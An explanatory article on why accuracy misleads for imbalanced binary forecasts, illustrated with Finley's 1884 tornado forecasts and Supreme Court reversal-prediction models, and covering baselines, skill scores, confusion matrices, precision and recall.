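# Evaluating binary forecasts when one outcome dominates: why accuracy misleads and which metrics reveal the errors

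## How a lopsided outcome inflates accuracy

A binary forecast predicts which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether a tornado will strike a district this afternoon or whether an appeals court will uphold or overturn a ruling. The most natural score for a series of these forecasts is *accuracy*, the share that were right. Accuracy becomes misleading when one outcome occurs more often than the other. An outcome's *base rate* is the share of cases in which it occurs, and statisticians speak of *class imbalance* when one base rate is well above the other. A forecaster can then score a high accuracy without looking at a single case by predicting the more common outcome every time, which is called a *constant forecast*.

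A binary forecast has four possible results. Here the rare outcome is the one to detect, called the *positive class*. A forecast is correct if it predicts the rare outcome and that outcome happens, or if it predicts the dominant outcome and that outcome happens. A *false positive* is a prediction of the rare outcome when the dominant one happens. A *false negative* is a prediction of the dominant outcome when the rare one happens. Accuracy is the number of correct forecasts of both kinds divided by the total number of forecasts, so it doesn't show how many of the correct forecasts were of the rare outcome.

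### Finley's tornado forecasts

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the classic case in detail. Sergeant John Park Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather observations, issued experimental tornado forecasts in March, April and May 1884. Twice a day he studied the surface weather map and declared conditions "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Most forecasts covered the next eight hours, though some in May covered sixteen. For scoring, Finley treated "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. In July the *American Meteorological Journal* published the results, with percentages correct that were mostly above 95.

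Finley printed no two-by-two table. Pooling all the published counts gives this one:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: tornado** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **Forecast: no tornado** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct "no tornado" calls) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6% of the time. His 28 hits account for one percentage point of that. The other 95.6 points come from correctly forecasting "no tornado" in places where tornadoes almost never occurred.

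A month after Finley's paper appeared, *Science* published a letter signed only "G", which Beh (2024) quotes in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*. It pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. In September 1884 Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the U.S. Geological Survey, made the same objection at greater length in the journal that had published Finley. Beh conjectures that Gilbert was "G", but knows of nothing in the literature to confirm it. A forecast of "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reproduces the opening of Gilbert's paper, which credits Finley with "encouraging progress" and then objects that he counted correct forecasts of a rare event and correct forecasts of its absence as if they were equally difficult.

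Gilbert also wrote that the constant forecast would beat Finley in every published period. By Finley's counts, it does so in three of the four.

| Period | Forecasts | Tornado forecasts: right / wrong | Finley's accuracy | Accuracy of "never a tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 771 | 6 / 37 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 934 | 11 / 14 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 558 | 8 / 2 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
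| May, 16-hour | 540 | 3 / 19 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

A forecaster beats the constant forecast of "no tornado" on accuracy only when more than half of the tornado predictions come true. Changing one forecast from "no tornado" to "tornado" adds a correct forecast if a tornado comes and removes one if none does. Over the whole season, Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times and wrong 72 times, so he finished 44 correct forecasts behind the constant forecast. His 8-hour forecasts for May were the exception because 8 of the 10 tornado predictions came true, which put him 6 ahead.

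That requirement is hard to meet for an event with a base rate of 1.8%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, estimates that about 2 of 100 tornado forecasts would be hits by chance. Finley had 28. His forecasts clearly carried information about where tornadoes would form, yet their accuracy of 96.6% is below the 98.2% of a forecast that carried none. Accuracy is therefore misleading whether 96.6% is read alone, which suggests near-perfect skill, or compared with 98.2%, which suggests no skill at all.

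Finley acknowledged that the reports behind the table were incomplete when he wrote and came from some 800 stations, too few to cover the districts. If a tornado struck a district marked "unfavorable" and nobody reported it, the forecast was counted as correct. When the rare outcome is also hard to observe, undercounting it can raise accuracy further.

Several of Finley's critics went on to invent replacement scores. In 1888 the mathematician Myrick Doolittle wrote that Finley had calculated the overall percentage correctly, and had thereby supplied "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". Doolittle objected that the percentage averages together very different classes of prediction.

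### The arithmetic behind the problem

One can write that average down exactly. Accuracy equals the base rate of the rare outcome times the share of rare outcomes the forecaster caught, plus the base rate of the dominant outcome times the share of dominant outcomes the forecaster caught. Let $p$ be the base rate of the rare outcome, $r$ the share of rare outcomes caught and $d$ the share of dominant outcomes caught. Then

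$$\text{accuracy} = p\,r + (1-p)\,d$$

The identity needs no assumptions. If 27 of every 100 cases have the rare outcome and the forecaster catches a third of them, those cases add 9 correct calls. Correct calls on the dominant outcome are counted the same way, and the two counts add up to the total number of correct calls.

For Finley, $p$ is 51/2,803, or 1.8%. He correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes ($r$ = 54.9%) and 2,680 of 2,752 non-tornadoes ($d$ = 97.4%). His accuracy is therefore 0.018 × 0.549 + 0.982 × 0.974 = 0.010 + 0.956, or 96.6%. The constant forecast has $r$ = 0 and $d$ = 1, so its accuracy is $1-p$, the base rate of the dominant outcome, or 98.2%. Compared with Finley's forecasts, it loses 1.0 percentage point by missing the tornadoes he caught but gains 2.6 points by avoiding his false alarms.

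The base rates act as weights, and they depend on the set of cases, not on the forecaster. In the next table, three invented forecasters stay the same and only the split between the outcomes changes. The middle split, 73/27, is close to that of recent Supreme Court decisions, and 98/2 is close to Finley's.

| Forecaster | 50/50 | 73/27 | 98/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the dominant outcome | 50.0% | 73.0% | 98.0% |
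| Catches 60% of rare outcomes and 90% of dominant ones | 75.0% | 81.9% | 89.4% |
| Catches every rare outcome and 90% of dominant ones | 95.0% | 92.7% | 90.2% |

The constant forecast has by far the lowest accuracy at an even split but the highest at 98/2, where it beats even a forecaster who never misses a rare outcome. The two lower rows differ in the share of rare outcomes predicted, which rises from 60% to 100%. This very large improvement adds 20 points of accuracy at 50/50, about 11 at 73/27 and less than one at 98/2.

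The identity also gives the trade-off between the two outcomes. If a forecaster correctly predicts one percentage point fewer of the dominant outcomes, keeping the same accuracy requires correctly predicting one point more of the rare ones at 50/50, 2.7 points more at 73/27, and 49 points more at 98/2. Tuning a forecasting method to maximise accuracy on a very lopsided set therefore tends to produce a method that hardly ever predicts the rare outcome.

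Even with the milder 73/27 imbalance, a forecaster who always predicts the dominant outcome is 73% accurate. So is one who correctly predicts half of the rare outcomes and about 81.5% of the dominant ones. The second forecaster has learned something about the cases, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### Why some courts mostly affirm and the Supreme Court mostly reverses

Court decisions make a good running example because the more common outcome changes from one court to the next. Most federal cases in the United States begin in a district court, which holds the trial. The losing party can appeal to a court of appeals, usually called a circuit court, which may *affirm* the ruling, leaving it in place, or *reverse* it. The loser at that stage can ask the Supreme Court to review the case, and if the Court agrees, it also affirms or reverses.

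Agrawal, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Affirm or Reverse?*, assembled about 15,000 district court rulings that circuit courts had reviewed and about 4,300 circuit court rulings that the Supreme Court had reviewed. The circuit courts affirmed 78% of the time and the Supreme Court 34.7% of the time. A person who knew no law could therefore predict the circuit courts' decisions with 78% accuracy by always guessing "affirm" and the Supreme Court's with 65% accuracy by always guessing "reverse".

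Much of the difference comes from how cases arrive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), federal law requires the circuit courts to decide every appeal from a final district court decision. The 12 regional circuits decided 24,318 cases on the merits in the 2025 fiscal year. Because a losing party can appeal without permission, many of the rulings under review contain no serious error. *The Futility of Appeal* (2005), which calls the pattern the "affirmance effect", also considers judges' political attitudes and psychological preferences for the status quo and for inaction as possible explanations.

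The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. In its 2024 Term (OT2024), which began in October 2024, it received 3,856 filings and heard argument in 73 cases. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) explains that the justices usually decline a case when they think the lower court got it right, so the cases they accept lean towards rulings they suspect are wrong. Always predicting reversal would have been right in 73% of cases that term. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 - Present)* shows a similar rate since 2007, with 938 reversals in 1,313 decisions (71.4%).

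The justices also take cases for reasons other than suspected error, which helps to explain why affirmances are uncommon but do occur. The Congressional Research Service notes that often around 70% of the Court's docket involves apparent conflicts between lower courts over the same legal question. When the justices take a case to settle such a conflict, they may well agree with the ruling under review. Still, selection seems to explain most of the high reversal rate. Similarly, the Texas Supreme Court hears mostly petitions for review, and Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics* reports that it reversed in 75.8% of its argued cases in the 2025–2026 term.

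A base rate describes a particular set of cases, so it changes when the set changes. Agrawal and colleagues observe that if one counted each refusal to hear a case as an affirmance, the Supreme Court would look much more like a circuit court. It would in fact affirm far more often than one. Ballotpedia counts 47 reversals for OT2024, a little over 1% of the 3,856 filings. Predicting that the Court won't hear argument would be right for roughly 98% of the same filings, which is almost exactly Finley's imbalance.

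The share of affirmances in circuit courts also depends on which cases are counted. A U.S. Courts table for the year to September 2025 lists 572 cases that the First Circuit, which covers part of New England and Puerto Rico, decided on the merits. It affirmed 428 and reversed 76, and the rest ended in some other way, such as dismissal. Affirmances are 75% of all 572 cases but 85% of those that ended in a plain affirmance or reversal, which are the only ones a binary forecast can cover. The 78% figure may not hold for circuit courts in general, because Agrawal and colleagues left out about 25,000 unpublished decisions whose outcomes they did not know. *Federal Appeals Court Reversal Rates Show Disparities* (Stanzione, 2016) reports a national reversal rate of only 8.6% for 2015. The two figures cover different years and different pools of cases, but the gap suggests that always predicting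 "affirm" would often be right more than 78% of the time.

### When accuracy is good enough

Accuracy works well as the only score when the two outcomes occur about equally often and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. At an even split, the identity reduces to the plain average of $r$ and $d$, and a constant forecast scores 50% whichever outcome it names. An accuracy of 75% might still mean 75% of each outcome, or all of one and half of the other, but the difference doesn't matter to people using the forecasts if the errors are equally harmful.

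When both kinds of error do equal harm, accuracy correctly ranks forecasts by the total harm their errors do, even if one outcome dominates. If a false alarm in 1884 had been as bad as an unforeseen tornado, "never a tornado" would have been the better policy, with 44 fewer errors. Few people living in a tornado district would accept that the two are equally bad. Even when the errors are equally harmful, an accuracy percentage from a lopsided set can't be interpreted on its own. An accuracy of 82% is 32 points better than always forecasting the more common outcome when the split is even, 9 points better when it is 73/27, and 16 points worse when it is 98/2.

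## Choosing the baseline a forecast must beat

When one outcome dominates, an accuracy percentage can't be interpreted alone. It has to be compared with the score of a *baseline*, a simple rule that the forecast must beat to show skill. A forecaster must have been able to apply the rule before knowing the outcomes, and it has to be scored on the same cases as the forecast. Several rules usually qualify, and their scores can differ widely, so a forecast may look excellent against one baseline and ordinary against another.

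### A model tested on two centuries of decisions

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, compared a forecasting model with several baselines on 28,080 cases that the US Supreme Court decided between 1816 and 2015. The cases came from the Supreme Court Database, in which legal scholars code each case's origin, subject and outcome.

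The model is a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random portion of the past data. Each tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as which circuit a case came from or how often a justice has voted to reverse, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. The model predicts each justice's vote separately and forecasts a reversal if a majority of the predicted votes are to reverse.

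Katz and colleagues trained the model only on terms before the one it was forecasting, because a model trained on the outcomes it is supposed to predict can score very well and still be useless for the next case. They started with 125 trees trained on decisions from 1791 to 1816 and added five each term, but built a new forest when a justice joined or left the Court.

The time between oral argument and decision, one of the model's inputs, is harder to reconcile with the restriction. Until the decision arrives, a forecaster knows only how long the case has been waiting. Katz and colleagues answer that a live forecast could be updated as the wait grows. If the historical test used the full delay, as their description suggests, its results are for forecasts made just before each decision, whereas the baselines below can be applied on the first day of the term.

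The model was right in 70.2% of cases. It correctly predicted about 50% of the reversals and 83% of the other decisions.

### Four candidate baselines

A **fair coin** is the weakest candidate. Anyone can use it in advance without knowing anything about the cases, and its expected accuracy is 50% however the outcomes are split. Katz and colleagues doubt that many legal experts would rely on one. A forecaster can beat it just by knowing which outcome is more common, because a coin flip doesn't use the base rate.

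The second candidate is a **constant forecast**. For the Supreme Court this is "always reverse", which Katz and colleagues describe as the common wisdom among lawyers. It assumes that the forecaster knows which outcome is dominant and that this outcome will stay dominant. A forecaster can use it in advance, as long as they choose the outcome before the results are known.

"Always reverse" would have been right in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms of the study, but in only 40.4% over the whole period (11,340 of 28,080), which is worse than a coin flip. "Never reverse" would have been right in 59.6%. Reversal was the less common outcome for most of the Court's history and became dominant only in recent decades. This is probably partly because the Court, like circuit courts today, had to decide many appeals it would now decline, until Congress gave it broad control over its docket in 1925.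 A lawyer in 1850 would have had no reason to adopt "always reverse", so a forecast that beats that rule over two centuries has shown little skill.

The third rule is to predict **the most frequent outcome in all past years**. A forecaster using it doesn't have to decide beforehand which outcome is dominant or use information from the future. But the rule gives a decision from 1820 as much weight as one from last year. By the end of the study, other decisions outnumbered reversals by 5,400. At about 80 decisions a term, the Court would have to reverse every case for nearly 70 years before this rule predicted a reversal. Katz and colleagues report that it had performed badly for the previous 50 years.

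The fourth rule predicts **the most frequent outcome in a recent window**, here the last ten terms, on the assumption that the coming term will resemble them. If the share of reversals jumped from 40% to 60% and stayed there, the rule would keep predicting "affirm" for about five terms. A two-term window would adjust sooner, but a single unusual term could also change the prediction.

The ten-term rule was right in 67.5% of the cases, nearly eight points more than "never reverse", because its forecast could change when the Court's behaviour did. It is by far the strongest of the four rules over this period, so it is the one the model should have to beat.

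### Hindsight in a baseline

The ten-term rule uses only earlier decisions to make each forecast, but Katz and colleagues chose the number ten with hindsight, because it gave close to the best case accuracy over the full two centuries. They acknowledge this and point out that it favours the baseline, so the model's lead is, if anything, understated. Tuning the model with hindsight would be a more worrying mistake in a published result, because it would bias the comparison in the model's favour.

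Hindsight helps a baseline more when it has more choices to fit and fewer cases to fit them to. In October Term 2019, by Ballotpedia's counts, the Supreme Court reversed 46 of 69 decisions, so "always reverse" scores 66.7%. A more refined baseline could predict, for each lower court, whichever outcome turned out to be more common among its cases. The Court affirmed all three cases from the Sixth Circuit, three of four from the Fourth and the only one from the Eighth, so this baseline predicts "affirm" for those courts and gets 52 cases right, or 75.4%.

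No one could have used this baseline in October 2019, because its whole gain of almost nine points came from hindsight. A forecaster who went by each circuit's majority in the previous term, counting ties as "reverse", would have predicted "affirm" for the Sixth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits and "reverse" for the rest. Those predictions would have been right 46 times, the same number as "always reverse".

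The critic in this example fits more than a dozen choices to 69 cases. Katz and colleagues fitted only the window length, to 28,080 cases, so hindsight probably gives their baseline a much smaller advantage, although they write that it "substantially hampers" their attempt to beat the baseline. Hindsight is easy to avoid by using, in each term, whichever window length has worked best up to then.

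### The skill score for accuracy

The model's lead over the ten-term rule is 2.7 percentage points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much room the baseline left. A *skill score* expresses the lead as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. If the forecast's accuracy is $A$ percent and the baseline's is $B$ percent, then

$$\text{skill score} = \frac{A - B}{100 - B}$$

For the model this is (70.2 − 67.5) / (100 − 67.5) = 2.7 / 32.5, or about 8%. The ten-term rule is wrong in 32.5 of every 100 cases and the model in 29.8, so the model makes about a twelfth fewer errors. Over the whole test, the model made roughly 760 more correct forecasts than the rule, or fewer than four more a term. It correctly predicted about three percentage points more of the reversals and two points more of the other decisions.

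The same 70.2% gives very different skill scores against weaker baselines.

| Baseline | Its accuracy, 1816–2015 | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 40.4% | 50% |
| Fair coin | 50.0% | 40% |
| Never reverse | 59.6% | 26% |
| Most frequent outcome in the last ten terms | 67.5% | 8% |

The rule based on all past years should give nearly the same result as "never reverse", since the two make the same forecast as long as past reversals are outnumbered by non-reversals. The same forecasts can therefore have a skill score of 50% against one baseline and 8% against another, so readers can't interpret a published skill score unless the baseline is named with it.

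For individual justices' votes, Katz and colleagues report 71.9% accuracy against 66.2% for the ten-term rule, which gives a skill score of 17%. Their separate figures for votes to reverse and other votes imply an accuracy closer to 70.3%, which would lower the skill score to 12%. With either figure, the model improved on the baseline more for votes than for cases.

A skill score of zero means that the forecast only matched the baseline, and a negative score means that it did worse. Finley's tornado forecasts score −86% against a baseline of always predicting "no tornado", because they made 95 errors and the baseline made only 51. When the baseline is nearly perfect, small differences in accuracy change the score sharply. A forecast that is one percentage point more accurate than its baseline scores 3% if the baseline is 67.5% accurate, but 50% if the baseline is 98% accurate, and in the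 second case the lead may rest on a handful of cases.

### Whether the lead could be luck

Katz and colleagues ran three statistical tests on the model's results. Each gives a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this good if the model had no more skill than the baseline. They describe one, a *binomial test*, as comparing the number of correct forecasts with what a fair coin would achieve.

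With an uneven split, passing that test against a coin toss is nearly automatic. "Never reverse" would pass it on these 28,080 cases with a p-value below $10^{-200}$, although the rule uses no information about any case. Even in a single modern term, OT2024, "always reverse" was right in 47 of 63 decisions, and a coin would get at least that many right less than once in 10,000 tries. The test can rule out coin-tossing, but no sensible critic would offer that as the explanation for a forecaster's success.

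The published p-value also doesn't match the test described. Katz and colleagues report about $10^{-19}$ for cases, but testing 70.2% of 28,080 against a coin flip would give less than $10^{-1000}$. Testing against the ten-term rule's 67.5% gives a much closer value, about $10^{-22}$ from the rounded percentages. They may have run this more useful test but described the coin-flip test. Comparing the two forecasts case by case would be an even better way to test a small lead.

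The two remaining tests compare the model with the ten-term rule and treat each term as one observation. A *paired t-test* checks whether the model's average lead in accuracy over the baseline is larger than the variation in that lead from term to term would explain. It gave a p-value of about $10^{-5}$. A *Wilcoxon rank-sum test* ranks the accuracies of both across all terms and checks whether the model's tend to be higher. It gave a p-value of 0.03, which is much weaker evidence. The rank-sum test makes fewer assumptions about how the accuracies are distributed, but it doesn't match the two scores from each term. If some terms are hard for both the model and the baseline, a small, steady lead is difficult to detect without that pairing, which probably explains much of the gap between the p-values.

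These tests are useful because they use a baseline that a critic might actually propose, and because they count every term equally, so a few busy terms can't produce the result by themselves. But they also treat the terms as unrelated to one another, which is doubtful because the model's lead came in long stretches. Katz and colleagues kept a running tally of terms won and lost against the ten-term rule. The model did poorly at first, when it had little data to learn from, and beat the rule consistently only after the Civil War, particularly from 1888, when Melville Fuller became Chief Justice. Over the last century of the test it led by nearly 5%. The average lead of 2.7 points therefore isn't a good guide to how the model did in any one era, including the most recent.

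### How far the baseline moves from term to term

The model's advantage over both "always reverse" and the ten-term rule shrank again under John Roberts, Chief Justice since 2005. Katz and colleagues took this as a sign that the Roberts Court is less predictable than the Courts just before it, but said they couldn't tell whether anything systematic had changed.

A stronger baseline may be part of the explanation. In the last five terms of the test, OT2010 to OT2014, Ballotpedia counts 268 reversals and 115 affirmances, so always predicting reversal would have been right 70.0% of the time. That is almost equal to the model's average accuracy over two centuries, so the model would have had to do better than its average to keep its usual lead.

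The next table covers the ten terms from OT2015 to OT2024. It leaves out cases that were neither plainly reversed nor plainly affirmed, so some percentages differ slightly from Ballotpedia's. The last column gives the skill score relative to "always reverse" for an imaginary forecaster who gets 75% of cases right in every term.

| Term | Reversed | Affirmed | Accuracy of "always reverse" | Skill score of a 75% forecaster |
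|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT2015 | 55 | 31 | 64.0% | 31% |
| OT2016 | 56 | 15 | 78.9% | −18% |
| OT2017 | 52 | 19 | 73.2% | 7% |
| OT2018 | 47 | 27 | 63.5% | 31% |
| OT2019 | 46 | 23 | 66.7% | 25% |
| OT2020 | 55 | 14 | 79.7% | −23% |
| OT2021 | 54 | 12 | 81.8% | −38% |
| OT2022 | 42 | 17 | 71.2% | 13% |
| OT2023 | 44 | 15 | 74.6% | 2% |
| OT2024 | 47 | 16 | 74.6% | 2% |

The baseline rose by 18 points between OT2018 and OT2021. A forecaster who was 75% accurate in both terms would have beaten it in OT2018 and fallen short of it in OT2021. Comparing each term with a long-run average would hide this change, because 75% is about four points above the average reversal rate since 2007 but almost seven points below what "always reverse" achieved on the OT2021 cases.

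Reversals outnumbered affirmances in every term from OT2007 to OT2024, so for any term since OT2017, a window of any length from one to ten terms gives the same forecast, "reverse". The ten-term rule is now the same baseline as "always reverse", and choosing the window with hindsight is no longer a problem as long as reversal stays dominant. A forecaster still can't know in October how well the baseline will score by the following summer.

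Counting errors and counting rules also change the baseline. For OT2009, Ballotpedia's text gives 59 reversals and its table gives 66, so the reversal rate for that term's 83 decisions is either about 71% or about 80%. Vladeck (2026) complains in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, an issue of a newsletter about the Court, that almost nobody keeps accurate statistics from term to term, mostly because people stop counting at some arbitrary point over the summer.

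Ballotpedia's series ends with OT2024, as did the Supreme Court Database when Pew Research Center used it to analyze the Court's rulings. Partial evidence for OT2025 suggests somewhat fewer reversals. *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* (Overley, 2026) reports that the justices found fault with circuit rulings less often than in the preceding terms. Lawyers suggested that circuit judges were getting better at anticipating the Court's conservative majority. *How the 5th Circuit Fared in the October 2025 SCOTUS Term* (Curriden, 2026) counts eight Fifth Circuit rulings reversed or vacated (set aside) and three affirmed, so 73% went against the circuit. The term before, the Court reversed ten of 13 Fifth Circuit cases, or 77%, according to SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025). Eleven cases from one circuit are too few to establish a national trend. Even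 for the whole term, Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* lists only 57 argued cases decided by written opinion, so a single decision moves the reversal share by almost two percentage points.

OT2025 also had more *summary reversals*, in which the Court overturns a ruling without full briefing or oral argument. In *Bonus 232*, Vladeck counted eight by June 2026, after two in OT2024 and none in OT2023. Including them raises the baseline because they are all reversals by definition. Eight more in OT2024 would have raised that term's share of reversals from 74.6% to 77.5%. The baseline for a forecaster who predicts only argued cases should leave out summary reversals.

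## Building the confusion matrix and reading precision and recall

A skill score shows how far a forecast beats its baseline, but not which outcome the forecaster tends to get wrong. A *confusion matrix* does show this. It is a two-by-two table that counts forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and what happened, like the table of Finley's tornado forecasts. Building and using one takes four steps:

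1. Choose the positive class, which is usually the rare outcome.
2. Decide which results count as each outcome and which cases to leave out.
3. Count the cases in each of the four cells.
4. Compute precision and recall for each outcome separately.

*Precision* is the share of cases predicted to be in a class that really were in it. *Recall* is the share of cases in a class that the forecaster predicted to be in it. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases outside the positive class that the forecaster wrongly put in it. If TP and FP are the true and false positives, and TN and FN the true and false negatives, then

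$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity", and meteorologists call it the "probability of detection". Meteorologists also use the "false alarm ratio", which is the share of warnings that were wrong, or one minus precision. This ratio is easily confused with the "false alarm rate", a term they sometimes use for the false positive rate.

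### Defining the two outcomes

Affirmance is the positive class here because it is the rare outcome at the modern Supreme Court. Some outcomes are hard to classify because the Court can do more than simply affirm or reverse. It can *vacate* a ruling, which sets it aside and usually sends the case back for a new decision, or affirm one part of a ruling and reverse another. It can also decide after argument that it should not have accepted a case and dismiss it, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

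Vacated rulings matter most because they are common, and anyone scoring a binary forecast has to decide how to classify them. The U.S. Supreme Court's own list of results gives "vacated and remanded" for *Republic of Hungary v. Simon* and *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers*, both from October Term 2024. *The Statistics* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review*'s annual tally, covers 59 cases from that term that the Court chose to review and decided with full opinions. It counts 31 as reversed, 13 as vacated and 15 as affirmed. Partial reversals count as reversals, and the tally leaves out three dismissed cases. The next table uses these counts to show how the definition changes the baseline.

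| Treatment of the doubtful cases | Reversed | Affirmed | Accuracy of "always reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count vacated rulings as reversed | 44 | 15 | 74.6% |
| Leave out vacated rulings | 31 | 15 | 67.4% |
| Count vacated rulings as affirmed | 31 | 28 | 52.5% |
| Count vacated rulings as reversed and dismissals as affirmed | 44 | 18 | 71.0% |
| Count vacated rulings as reversed and add 73 cases vacated by short order | 117 | 15 | 88.6% |

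The best definition depends on what the forecast is for. If the question is whether a ruling will survive, it makes sense to count reversed and vacated rulings together, because the party defending the ruling loses it either way. Counting vacated rulings as affirmed would be hard to justify, although it would split the outcomes almost evenly.

Forecasts for lower courts raise the same problem. The Supreme Court Database has 12 codes for what a lower court did with the decision it reviewed, including "modify", "affirmed and reversed (or vacated) in part" and "unusual disposition".

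The scorer also has to decide what counts as one case. *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025) counts *Trump v. CASA* three times because it overturned rulings from three circuits. This is reasonable in a scorecard of circuits, but a confusion matrix built this way would count one correct prediction three times.

Scorers should make these decisions before anyone knows the results. Kalshi, a prediction market, set its rule in advance for a contract on how many justices would side with the petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn the ruling. If the Court dismisses the case, the contract counts zero votes for the petitioner. Leaving dismissed cases out would be just as reasonable, but a scorer who chose between the two rules after seeing the forecasts could favour one forecaster.

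### Stiglitz's model and its test

Stiglitz built a model that predicts how each justice will vote. He *fine-tuned* Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, by training it further on votes from OT2010 to OT2023, then tested it on OT2024. The fifteen terms contain about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes.

Stiglitz used other language models to condense each case's lower court decision, briefs and oral argument transcript into a structured summary. The summary covered the legal issues, the likely consequences of adopting one rule over another, and how each justice questioned the two sides. The fine-tuned model used this summary to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. Stiglitz then simulated the nine votes 10,000 times, allowing for justices' tendency to vote together, and used the share that ended in reversal as the case's probability of reversal.

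The forecasts use only information available when oral argument ends. They exclude press commentary and the time the Court took to decide, which Katz and colleagues' model used. Like Katz and colleagues, Stiglitz trained only on cases from earlier terms. Cases from the same term share influences such as the political climate and relations among the justices, so training on some of them could reveal information about the rest.

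Llama's original training data is unlikely to have included the decisions, because Meta published the model in July 2024, before the term began. The summaries could still contain hints of the outcomes if any of the language models that wrote them had been trained on text about the decisions.

The test excluded emergency applications and cases that were dismissed, leaving 56 cases with 41 reversals and 15 affirmances. The *Harvard Law Review* also counted 15 affirmances, so Stiglitz evidently counted vacated rulings as reversals.

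### Recovering the matrix from published figures

Stiglitz reports precision, recall and the number of cases for each outcome, but not the four counts.

| Outcome | Precision | Recall | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm | 0.78 | 0.47 | 15 |
| Reverse | 0.83 | 0.95 | 41 |

A reader can work out the counts because they must be whole numbers. A recall of 0.47 on 15 affirmances means that the model predicted 7 correctly and missed 8, since 6 correct would give 0.40 and 8 would give 0.53. If those 7 are 78% of the model's "affirm" forecasts, it made 9 such forecasts, and 2 were wrong. The Court reversed in those 2 cases, so the model correctly predicted the other 39 of the 41 reversals.

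| | Court affirmed | Court reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: affirm** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| **Forecast: reverse** | 8 | 39 | 47 |
| **Total** | 15 | 41 | 56 |

The reversal figures, which this calculation didn't use, confirm the result. The model caught 39 of 41 reversals (recall 0.95), and 39 of its 47 "reverse" forecasts were right (precision 0.83).

The rows show that the model predicted "affirm" 9 times and was right 7 times, and predicted "reverse" 47 times and was right 39 times. The columns show that it correctly predicted 7 of the 15 affirmances and 39 of the 41 reversals. Overall, it was right in 46 of 56 cases (82%), while always predicting "reverse" would have been right in 41 (73%). The difference is only five cases, so luck could account for part of it.

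The totals also show that the model predicted reversal too often, 47 times when the Court reversed 41 times.

This method works less well with larger numbers. Stiglitz also gives precision and recall for 501 individual votes, but several slightly different matrices fit those rounded figures. Publishing the counts avoids this problem and makes mistakes easier to find. *The Statistics*, for example, prints 35.2% as the share of cases vacated, but the counts beside it, 13 of 59, give 22%.

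Converting percentages to counts can also reveal a contradiction. Stiglitz reports 87% accuracy on 23 unanimous cases, which means three errors, but elsewhere he names five unanimous affirmances that the model got wrong.

### What the figures tell a litigant

A litigant waiting for a decision knows the forecast but not the outcome, so precision is the more useful figure. For example, a company defending its circuit court win could use the base rate in the test to estimate a 27% chance that the Court will affirm. That estimate rises to 78% (7 of 9) if the model predicts "affirm" and falls to 17% (8 of 47) if it predicts "reverse".

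An "affirm" forecast should therefore change the company's expectations far more than a "reverse" forecast. But "affirm" forecasts are much less common, so most litigants would only see their estimate move from 27% to 17%. These percentages are rough guides at best, especially the 78%, which is based on nine forecasts.

Recall matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the model at all. A law firm using it would have had advance notice of 7 of the 15 affirmances and 39 of the 41 reversals.

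The missed affirmances include *Kousisis v. United States*, a fraud case in which all nine justices voted to affirm, so not all of them were close cases. Stiglitz suggests that the model had only weak signals in such cases, perhaps because they depended on technical questions, and so predicted the more common outcome.

The false positive rate for affirmance is 5%, because 2 of the 41 reversals were wrongly forecast as "affirm." Those same two errors make up 22% of the 9 "affirm" forecasts. Precision reflects this higher error rate because its denominator is the number of "affirm" forecasts rather than the number of reversals.

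The difference grows as the positive class becomes rarer. Finley's false positive rate was only 2.6%, because he had 72 false alarms in 2,752 cases without a tornado. Yet 72% of his tornado forecasts were wrong. If $p$ is the base rate of the positive class, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

The model's precision is 78% when 27% of cases are affirmances. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would be about 91% if half the cases were affirmances and about a third if 5% were. A precision figure from one court therefore can't be applied to another with a different base rate, even if the forecaster distinguishes the two outcomes equally well in both.

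### Why both outcomes need a row

If reversal is the positive class instead, the four counts stay the same but their names change. The 8 missed affirmances, for example, change from false negatives to false positives. The model's precision and recall then look much better.

| | Stiglitz's model | "Always reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirmance as the positive class** | | |
| Precision | 78% | undefined (no "affirm" forecasts) |
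| Recall | 47% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0% |
| **Reversal as the positive class** | | |
| Precision | 83% | 73% |
| Recall | 95% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 53% | 100% |

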